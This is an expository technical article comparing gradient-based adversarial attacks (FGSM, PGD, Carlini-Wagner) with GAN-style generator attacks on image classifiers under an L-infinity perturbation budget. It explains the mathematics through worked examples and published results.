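# GANs and gradient methods as ways of searching for adversarial examples under an L-infinity bound

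## Adversarial examples, the perturbation budget and the two ways of searching

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture as a grid of numbers and return a label. A person typically sees no difference between the altered picture and the original, but the network labels them differently. Researchers search for such pictures in two main ways. They can start from one picture and follow the gradient of the model's error, or train a second neural network, originally one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), to output the alteration directly.

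The standard adversarial example starts from a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to the photograph, and GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, changed its label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the example and gives the new label as "gibbon". No pixel value changed by more than 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

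Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) note in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that models misclassify adversarial examples far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger. The errors come from the pattern of the change, so the attacker has to search for a pattern that causes them.

### The attacker's problem

Write x for the original input, a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and y for its correct label. The classifier is f. Its loss, L(f(x), y), is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and tries to make the loss as large as possible:

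maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute change made to any single coordinate of the input x, and the attacker's budget ε is the limit on that change. Each coordinate must also stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white) so that the result is a valid picture. Together, the two conditions define a box around x in which coordinate i may take any value from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). Both kinds of attack search inside this ε-box.

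An L-infinity bound limits how much each pixel can change but not how many can change, so the attacker shifts every pixel a little. Kurakin and colleagues contrast this setting with an attack on face recognition that made large changes, but only to the pixels on a pair of glasses frames.

No known method solves this problem exactly for a large network. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) explains that the optimisation problem is non-convex, so the exact optimum is very hard to find and attackers settle for approximations. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence that the network is robust, because the box may contain a damaging point that the attack did not reach.

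A perturbation budget has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the inputs. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. This lets an attacker move each pixel almost a third of the way from black to white, but each pixel records roughly "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the altered digits. A budget above 0.5 would be too large because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker could then turn any image into a uniform grey square.

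Colour photographs need much smaller budgets. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, or 8/255 (about 0.031). For ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into many more classes, papers commonly use 8/255 or 16/255. Kurakin and colleagues tried budgets from 2 to 128 steps on ImageNet and then kept to 16 or below, because people see such changes as slight noise if they see them at all. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) still uses 16/255 for its benchmark.

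These figures are conventions, not measured limits of human sight. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) describes 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 as slightly perceptible. Older papers also use other scales. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy report CIFAR-10 results at ε = 0.1, but on rescaled images, so their figure is not directly comparable with 0.031.

The problem as written describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t in advance and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) instead, which flips the sign of every step in the methods below. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another, so Kurakin and colleagues also targeted the class the model rated least likely, which can make it mistake a dog for an airplane. Targeted attacks also tend to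 get more computation. Wang and colleagues, for example, allow 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one.

### Following the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, also used to train neural networks, computes all the entries in one backward pass.

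Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy built the simplest attack on this quantity by treating the loss as if it were linear near x. If gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i, then a perturbation δ raises a linear loss by the sum of all the products gᵢδᵢ. Each product is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

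In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes one gradient, moves every pixel up or down by ε according to the gradient's sign at that pixel, and clips any value that leaves the valid range. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, no other perturbation within the same L-infinity bound does more damage. For deep networks, FGSM only approximates the most damaging perturbation, though often well enough. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of the networks that Goodfellow and his co-authors tested misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed rather than for the best possible result.

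The obvious improvement is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method, and most later papers call it I-FGSM:

x₀ = x, and then xₜ₊₁ = Clip[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))]

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any coordinate outside the ε-box to the nearest value inside it. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per iteration, on a scale of 0 to 255, and chose the number of iterations heuristically as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. This gives 10 iterations for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough to reach the edge of the box.

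Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update. Projection moves a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it, which for a box is the same as clipping. Mądry and colleagues add a random start, so the search begins at a random point within the budget instead of at x. They also use restarts, rerunning the attack from new random points and keeping the most damaging result.

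A made-up input with three pixels shows one update. The budget is ε = 0.10 and the step size is α = 0.04.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value x | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Range allowed by the ε-box | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.85 to 1.00 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Current value xₜ | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Gradient at xₜ | +0.7 | +2.1 | −0.003 |
| After the sign step | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.13 |
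| After clipping, xₜ₊₁ | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The step would take pixel 1 past the budget and pixel 2 past pure white, so the method clips both. Pixel 3 moves by the full 0.04 even though its gradient is tiny, because the method uses only the gradient's sign. The perturbation is now (+0.10, +0.05, −0.07), with an L-infinity norm of 0.10.

The damage PGD does depends on how long it runs. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier on PGD examples to make it resistant, then attacked it at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a similarly trained network attacked at 8/255 had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20. Whether a generator beats PGD therefore depends on how many steps and restarts PGD is given. Recent work often adds a tougher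 test. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), for instance, supplements PGD with AutoAttack, a standardised set of complementary attacks.

### Training a network to produce the perturbation

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced GANs as a way of making new data that resemble a given collection, with no thought of attacking classifiers. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into, say, an image. The discriminator D receives an image and estimates the probability that it came from the real collection and not from G. The inventors compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. In symbols, the two networks play the game

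min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E denotes an average, over real images in one term and over random numbers in the other. Training alternates between the networks. A few examples, real and generated, improve D at telling them apart, and then the gradient of D's output, passed back into G, improves the fakes. In theory the game ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and D can do no better than answer ½ every time.

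This generator can attack a classifier if it takes the picture x as input, outputs a perturbation instead of a finished image, and is trained with an added loss term that rewards fooling the classifier. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed AdvGAN, the best-known design of this kind, which keeps the discriminator to make the altered pictures look real.

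The generator must also stay within the budget. Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, ensure this by passing the generator's output through tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, and multiplying by ε. The altered picture is x + ε · G(x; θ), where θ are the generator's weights. No pixel can change by more than ε, whatever the weights, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 puts the result in the ε-box.

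What remains is to choose θ. Leaving aside any term for realism, the attacker solves

maximise over θ: the average, over many training pairs (x, y), of L(f(x + ε · G(x; θ)), y)

and does so with gradients. Backpropagation starts at the loss, runs backwards through the classifier f to the altered picture, and continues into the generator's weights. The first part of that route computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, which is exactly what FGSM and PGD use. If the attacker cannot differentiate the target, the gradients come from a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker can differentiate.

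Both methods use the gradients of a classifier, so it is misleading to contrast "GANs" with "gradients". PGD uses them to adjust δ separately for each picture. A generator attack uses them to adjust the generator's weights θ over a whole training set, after which a new picture needs only one forward pass. This is known as amortisation. The drawback is that the same weights must produce good perturbations for every picture, including pictures outside the training set, whereas PGD can tailor δ to each one.

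The term "GAN" is also out of date for much of this work. Zhao and colleagues replace the discriminator with the classifier itself, so no network in their system classifies pictures as real or fake. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains its generator to maximize the distance between the original and altered pictures in a surrogate network's internal features, within an L-infinity budget, and its objective has no real-or-fake term either. Wang and colleagues sort more than a hundred transfer attacks into classes and define the generator class only by whether an attack trains a generator.

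### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target's gradients throughout. PGD needs this access when it runs directly on the target. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "semi-whitebox" for a generator that needs the target's gradients only during training and can then run without access to the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker never has access to the target's gradients.

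Some black-box attackers query the target and adjust the perturbation according to the scores or labels it returns. Others never query the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies this stricter case, in which the attacker builds the perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. PGD on a surrogate and a generator trained on a surrogate are both transfer attacks, so the choice between gradient and generator is separate from how much access the attacker has to the target.

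Researchers measure an attack by its success rate and by the model's robust accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, which is any wrong label in an untargeted attack and the chosen label in a targeted one. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate are easy to convert into each other only if both are measured over the same inputs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labels 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Its error rate under attack is therefore 54.2% over all images. The attack's success rate is about 47.5% over only the images that the network originally labeled correctly, assuming the attack never accidentally corrects a mistake.

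Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also depend on whether the examples are tested on the model used to make them. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) made untargeted examples on an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3. I-FGSM fooled that classifier every time, and FGSM fooled it 72.3% of the time. When the researchers tested the same images on Inception v4, I-FGSM succeeded on 22.8% and FGSM on 28.2%.

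The claim that generators find adversarial examples more effectively than gradient attacks must therefore be made more specific before anyone can test it. It may mean that a generator has a higher success rate against the same target at the same budget, in which case the result depends heavily on how many steps and restarts PGD is given. It may mean that the generator's perturbations transfer better to models the attacker has not seen. Or it may mean that a generator needs less computation, which depends on how many images the attacker wants to alter, because the generator must be trained before it can alter the first one.

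## Theory: what the L-infinity bound leaves to search

### The size of the box

The sides of the ε-box are parallel to the axes, so the attacker can set each pixel value independently. This also makes projection onto the box easy, which *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives as a reason the box is commonly used.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and at ε = 0.3 each can vary over an interval of at most 0.6, so this box fills at most 0.6^784, or about 10^-174, of the cube of all possible pictures. If every pixel started at pure black or pure white, as most MNIST pixels nearly do, each could move only one way and the share would fall to about 10^-410. These numbers make the constraint look tighter than it is, because the share shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. Even a box that allowed 99% of the range in every coordinate would fill only 0.04% of the cube.

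The bound leaves too many candidate pictures to test one by one. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). At a budget of 8/255, each value can move up to 8 steps down or up, which gives up to 17 integer settings per value and up to about 10^3780 candidate pictures. An attacker who considers only the corners of the box, where every value moves by the full budget, still has about 10^925 candidates. A computer that tested a trillion corners per second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10^28 of them.

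Gradient methods treat pixel values as continuous, but image files store whole numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner solve the continuous problem and round the result. Rounding can spoil an attack that makes very small changes. When it does, they repair the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their experiments. A corner of the L-infinity box needs no rounding if the bound is a whole number of pixel levels.

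### The best perturbation for a linear model

With a linear model, the attacker can find the best of all these points without trying any of them. Suppose the model computes a score wᵀx + b and the attacker wants to raise it. The reasoning behind FGSM is exact here, with the weights w in place of the gradient. Every pixel contributes its maximum, ε|wᵢ|, if the attacker chooses

δ = ε · sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

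where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

If w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.45. An attacker who moved the pixels in proportion to their weights would choose (0.1, −0.033, 0.017) and gain only 0.34, because most of the allowed change to the second and third pixels would go unused. Keeping pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white) does not complicate the solution. If the first pixel starts at 0.95, it can rise by only 0.05 and the best gain drops to 0.30, but the best changes to the other two pixels stay the same.

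*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) proves a general version for other norms. Under an L2 bound, which limits the Euclidean length of δ, the best perturbation is proportional to the weights. For an L-infinity bound, the proof also gives the smallest budget that can work, which is the score's distance from the decision threshold divided by ‖w‖₁. In the example, ‖w‖₁ is 4.5, so a picture whose score is 0.36 short of the threshold needs a budget of at least 0.08. For a deep network, both results hold only for the linear approximation around x.

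The formula also shows why many tiny changes can have a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if the average absolute weight is m, the best perturbation changes the score by εmn. This grows with the number of input values n, while the largest change to any one value stays at ε. For a CIFAR-10 picture with ε = 8/255, the total is about 96m. Random noise of +ε or −ε on every value has the same L-infinity norm, but its contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the noise typically changes the score by about εm√n, or 1.7m.

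Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case with a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under the most damaging perturbation at ε = 0.25. They also trained a deep network on MNIST digits with ±ε added at random to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples lowered the figure to 17.9%, so random corners of the box are evidently poor substitutes for the damaging ones.

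Researchers dispute how far this reasoning applies to deep networks. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of pictures into regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces the regions along a straight line from a picture to its FGSM version. The line crosses many regions, significantly more than a line in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption that both pictures lie in the same linear region. But Carlini and Wagner found that the network's raw score for the target label changes almost linearly between a picture and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible if the score's slope changes at many points along the line but stays roughly the same. In that case, a single gradient gives a useful direction, and recomputing it along the way improves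 the result.

### Where the damaging points lie

Even for non-linear networks, gradient attacks tend to finish at or near corners. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 lie mostly on corners once the attack has converged, with similar results on ImageNet. *Square Attack* (2019), which searches without gradients, also reports that successful perturbations usually change every value by the full ε, except where that would push the value past black or white. These observations do not prove that the worst point in the box is always a corner, since a non-linear loss can peak in the interior.

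A corner of the box is also much farther from x than the centre of a face is, at a Euclidean distance of ε√n instead of ε.

| Pictures | Number of values n | Budget ε | Distance to a corner, ε√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 8/255 | 12.2 |

For comparison, changing a single value in a picture from its minimum to its maximum moves the picture by an L2 distance of 1. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack reached randomly chosen target labels at an average distance of 0.33, about a fifth of the distance to a corner at 8/255. Their L-infinity attack needed an average budget of 0.013, or about 3/255, compared with the usual 8/255.

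An undefended classifier therefore has adversarial examples well inside the usual L-infinity bound, and a competent GAN or gradient attack should find one. Differences between attacks are more likely to show on robust models, at smaller perturbation budgets, or when examples made for one model are used against another.

### Why a penalty on the norm stalls gradient descent

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the largest loss within it. An attacker might instead want the smallest budget that produces a chosen label. Carlini and Wagner first tried to find it by using gradient descent to minimise

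c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

where f drops to zero or below once the classifier gives the target label, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The results were very poor. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest coordinate, so its gradient is zero for every other coordinate, including one that is almost as large.

A made-up example with two coordinates shows the problem. The search starts at δ = (0.50, 0.49). In each step, the first term raises both coordinates by 0.008, and the norm term lowers the larger one by 0.020. The search moves to (0.488, 0.498), then to (0.496, 0.486). Each coordinate moves by about 0.01 per step, but most of that movement cancels, and the largest value falls by only 0.002 per step. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the norm term would lower one coordinate while the first term could still raise the other 3,071.

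Carlini and Wagner's remedy replaces the norm with a penalty on every coordinate above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

Here δᵢ is the size of the change to coordinate i. In the example, a threshold τ of 0.45 would penalise both coordinates at once, and both would fall by 0.012 per step. τ starts at 1. If the search ends with every δᵢ below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from the solution just found. Otherwise the search stops. Lowering τ from 1 to 8/255 takes 33 reductions.

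Carlini and Wagner compared this attack with I-FGSM, which they ran at different budgets to find the smallest that worked. On ImageNet, with randomly chosen target labels, their attack needed an average budget of 0.006 and I-FGSM needed 0.010. On CIFAR-10 the averages were almost equal, at 0.013 and 0.014, and I-FGSM was about ten times faster.

Projection avoids the difficulty by keeping the norm out of the objective. PGD follows the gradient of the loss alone, then clips each coordinate to its own interval. It does this whether or not a coordinate is the largest, so it cannot alternate between penalising one coordinate and another. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that PGD can still cycle through the same points because its step size is fixed. These cycles mainly waste time, since an attack that detects one can stop early and get the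 same result for the classifier.

### Searching only part of the box

A generator's outputs usually cover only a small part of the box. How much an attacker loses by searching only part of the box depends on how that part was chosen, and random choice is the best-measured case. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, attacked ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, on 10,000 pictures. For each picture they let PGD change only a random subset of the 150,528 pixel values, and they varied the size of the subset and the budget.

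The success rate turned out to depend on a single combination of the two:

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here dim X is the number of values in the picture, dim V is the number of dimensions the attacker can use, and p identifies the norm. For the L-infinity norm, p is infinite and q is 1, so an attacker who loses half the dimensions must double ε to keep the same success rate. For the L2 norm, q is 2, and multiplying ε by about 1.4 is enough. Networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

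Godfrey and colleagues derive the rule from a linear model, and the earlier example shows why it holds. With w = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, an attacker limited to two of the three pixels gains 0.40, 0.35 or 0.15, depending on the pair. The average is 0.30, two-thirds of the 0.45 gained by changing all three.

By this rule, PGD with a random quarter of the pixel values at 8/255 should do about as well as PGD with all of them at 2/255. On ResNet-50, the success rate dropped sharply only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the dimensions. The likely reason is that the classifier was so easy to fool that the attack didn't need its full budget. The success rate also starts high because Godfrey and colleagues counted every misclassified picture, including the roughly 27% that ResNet-50 gets wrong without an attack.

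Unlike these subsets, a generator's subset is selected by training. Suppose a generator compresses each picture to k numbers before expanding them into a perturbation, with no connections that bypass this bottleneck. Its perturbations then lie on a surface of at most k dimensions, however many pixels the picture has. The formula describes an average over random subsets, and Godfrey and colleagues note that well-chosen subspaces can probably do better, so putting k into the formula does not show that the generator needs an enormous budget.

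In the extreme case of a linear model, an attacker who knows w needs only two perturbations, ε · sign(w) to raise the score and −ε · sign(w) to lower it. After clipping to the valid range, these are optimal for every picture, even though the two points form a zero-dimensional set.

Some evidence suggests that small, well-chosen sets also work against deep networks. *Square Attack* starts its search from vertical stripes one pixel wide, each set to +ε or −ε in each colour, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this means 96 choices of sign, compared with 3,072 for an arbitrary corner. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) cite an experiment by Tramèr and colleagues that found only about 50 adversarial directions at right angles to one another.

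A generator can therefore succeed while covering very little of the box, if it covers the right part. The random-subspace result doesn't guarantee that training will find that part, or that one compact set of perturbations will work for every picture when the damaging signs vary. It does imply that a generator needs a larger L-infinity bound if it is restricted in a way that ignores the classifier. A generator limited to an arbitrary tenth of the pixel values should need a bound about ten times as large to match an equally well-optimized attack on all of them.

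### Keeping a generator inside the box

How a designer enforces the budget determines which points a generator can reach and how well it trains. Let u be the network's raw output for one pixel value. The designer can clip u to the range from −1 to 1 and multiply by ε, or use ε · tanh(u) or ε · sign(u). The table gives the resulting change at a budget of 8 pixel steps and, in brackets, the slope of that change with respect to u, as a fraction of ε. Training depends on the slope because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by it on the way to the generator's weights.

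| Raw output u | Clipping | ε · tanh(u) | ε · sign(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 steps (1.00) | 2.3 steps (0.92) | 8 steps (0) |
| 1.5 | 8 steps (0) | 7.2 steps (0.18) | 8 steps (0) |
| 3.0 | 8 steps (0) | 7.96 steps (0.01) | 8 steps (0) |

Clipping can reach every point within the budget, including the corners. But once u passes the limit for a pixel, the clipping function's slope is zero, so the gradient for that pixel cannot bring u back.

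Tanh always has some slope, though very little near the limit. It never reaches a corner exactly, but after rounding to whole steps, any u above about 1.72 gives the full 8 steps.

The sign function reaches only corners and has no useful gradient anywhere, so the attacker cannot train through it. *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026), a generator attack on time series such as records of power use, therefore trains with tanh and switches to sign when the attack is run. The switch makes the perturbation use the full budget, but it also turns a change of 0.1 steps into one of 8 steps, so the attack applies perturbations that the generator never produced in training.

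Baronov and colleagues also train a generator to imitate I-FGSM, and for this generator they keep tanh throughout. After several steps, I-FGSM's perturbations include values between −ε and +ε, which a generator restricted to sign could not reproduce.

A designer can also add a penalty on large perturbations to the training loss. A penalty alone does not guarantee the bound, because the generator can exceed the budget wherever the gain in classifier loss outweighs the penalty. A penalty on the L-infinity norm would again act on only the largest coordinate. Baronov and colleagues' imitation loss includes an optional penalty on the sum of squares, in addition to tanh. This penalty acts on every coordinate, but it pulls values towards zero, and so away from the corners, even when they are already within the budget.

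Another option is to shrink the whole perturbation when its largest coordinate exceeds ε, as Godfrey and colleagues do in their PGD experiments. A generator that did the same would keep the relative sizes of its changes, but one extreme value would reduce all the others and leave much of the budget unused.

For pictures, the final clip to the range from black to white also sets the slope to zero for any pixel that would leave that range. To avoid this, a designer can use tanh to map u directly onto the interval that the ε-box allows for that pixel:

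x′ᵢ = aᵢ + (bᵢ − aᵢ)(tanh(uᵢ) + 1)/2

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the lowest and highest values in that interval.

Carlini and Wagner used this substitution for the range from 0 to 1 and compared it with two kinds of clipping in L2 attacks on single MNIST digits. With one of their best objective functions and random target labels, all three methods always succeeded, at an average L2 distance of 3.47 with the substitution, 3.41 with projection after each step and 4.11 with clipping built into the objective. Clipping in the objective did worst because pixels could get stuck beyond the limit. Stuck pixels are probably less of a problem for a generator, because it uses the same weights for all pixels and pictures, so gradients from other pixels and pictures can still move a stuck one.

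## Theory: what a trained generator can gain over optimising each input

### An upper limit on every generator

For any picture, a generator's output is a single point in the ε-box, so it cannot cause a larger loss than the most damaging point in that box. Averaging over pictures gives

average of L(f(x + G(x)), y) ≤ average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

where G(x) is the generator's perturbation and each maximum covers all the perturbations allowed for that picture. Random inputs don't help a generator past this limit. As Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, point out, the expected loss over a distribution of perturbations cannot exceed the maximum either.

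An ideal generator could do as well on average as optimising each input separately. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) relies on an "interchangeability principle". Under certain technical conditions, picking the best point separately for every input gives the same average as picking the best rule for turning inputs into points, as long as there are no restrictions on the rule. A real generator is a network of fixed size, so it cannot represent every rule. Its training may also miss the best weights, and new pictures may differ from the training set. Most generators also receive only the picture, while the maximum for each input depends on the correct label too.

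A gradient attack can fall short of the same maximum for other reasons. With equal budget and equal access to the target, a generator does better only if it falls short by less. If the gradient attack finds the maximum for every image, a generator can at best match it.

The same argument applies to success rates if the loss is replaced by a score of 1 when the classifier is fooled and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier under an L-infinity bound of 8/255, and 20 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. No generator could have reduced it further, and the two they trained reduced it to 9.2% and 9.8%.

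Average loss and success rate can still rank two attacks differently. A classifier with two labels makes a mistake when its cross-entropy loss exceeds 0.69. An attack that reaches losses of 5.0 and 0.5 on two pictures averages 2.75 but fools the classifier on only one of them, while an attack that reaches 0.8 on both has a much lower average and fools it both times.

Dong and colleagues' results also show how much a generator can lose through amortisation. Their attack that fits a distribution of perturbations to each image separately reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%. When a generator predicted the same kind of distribution in one pass, accuracy was 9.2%. The difference was much smaller on a classifier trained to resist PGD, where accuracy was 49.97% with separate fitting and 50.46% with the generator.

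This loss is called the amortisation gap in research on variational autoencoders, which learn to compress and generate data. In these models, an encoder network predicts a distribution that could instead be optimised for each picture. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) compares the gap with the error from using too simple a family of distributions. The two were about equal on MNIST, but the amortisation gap was much larger on CIFAR. A larger encoder reduced it. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an encoder that is too expressive generalises worse, so making a generator larger may improve its attacks on the training pictures more than on new ones.

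### Where gradient search stops short

The simplest reason a generator can appear stronger than a gradient method is that the gradient method took too few steps. Dong and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on FGSM examples. Its accuracy was 79.9% under FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.1% under 20 steps of PGD. A generator compared only with FGSM could have appeared about 80 percentage points stronger on this classifier without finding any adversarial examples that PGD misses.

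Extra PGD steps eventually stop raising the loss. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the loss levelled off before the 20th step at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. This shows that the search had settled, but not that it had found the maximum. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports that PGD with a fixed step size levels off quickly, while Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, keeps improving and ends with a higher loss and lower robust accuracy.

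Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, allowed each gradient attack 2,000 evaluations of the model. The choice between 100 restarts of 20 steps and 5 restarts of 400 steps considerably affected the success rate. Different restarts can also produce similar adversarial examples. Dong and colleagues measured an average L2 distance of 1.56 between PGD examples from different random starts, compared with 1.95 between samples from their learned distributions. The more varied samples had about the same attack power.

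A search can also maximise its loss and still miss an adversarial example, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct label. Suppose that at one point in the box the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and two other labels 0.30 each. The classifier is still right, and the loss is 0.92. At another point it gives the correct label 0.45 and a single rival 0.55, so it is wrong, although the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point over the second, even though only the second is an adversarial example.

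Tests of a defence called feature scattering show how much an attack's objective can matter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Dong and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.9% under 20 steps of PGD and 68.8% under 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when PGD used a loss based on the margin between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, and to 37.5% under an attack on the network's features. Attackers could therefore do much better than ordinary PGD without a generator. A generator trained with cross-entropy would have the same poor objective as ordinary PGD.

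Gradient masking is a different problem, in which adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradients don't lead to them. In an extreme case, the loss is flat around the image and jumps only further away, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* describes a less extreme case. A small CIFAR-10 network trained in the usual way kept 5% accuracy under PGD, while one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct guesses, kept 56%. The second network's gradients were smaller and changed direction more erratically. Adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained networks still fooled it, which shows that it still had adversarial examples nearby.

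The gradients' erratic directions probably matter more than their small size. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so small gradients don't slow it down unless the computer rounds them to zero.

Training a generator does not by itself avoid gradient masking, because a generator trained on the masked classifier learns from the same misleading gradients that PGD uses. Training on a surrogate avoids them, but an attacker can also run PGD on the surrogate.

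Some gradient searches fail because of mistakes in the attack itself. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six automatic indicators of a failed search, together with fixes, and reports two previously unreported failures that affect many popular attack implementations. A generator that outperforms a faulty implementation of PGD may therefore do worse than a corrected one.

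### Local maxima and the effect of pooling inputs

Local maxima give a generator its best theoretical opportunity. Consider an input A with a single coordinate, where the perturbation δ can take any value from −1 to 1 and the loss is

f(δ) = max(−0.5δ, 3δ − 2)

The loss falls as δ goes from −1 to about 0.57, then rises steeply to its maximum of 1 at δ = +1. A gradient search that starts at 0 moves left, because the loss rises in that direction, and stops at −1 with a loss of 0.5.

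Random restarts solve this example with little computation. A start to the right of 0.57 leads to +1, and a uniformly random start lands there with probability 3/14, or about 21%. The chance that at least one of ten random starts reaches +1 is 1 − (11/14)¹⁰, or about 91%.

Restarts become less effective as the number of coordinates grows. If ten coordinates each had this loss and the total were their sum, a random start would lead to the best value in all ten about once in five million attempts. Most starts would still reach the best value in some coordinates, and so achieve part of the possible increase in the total loss.

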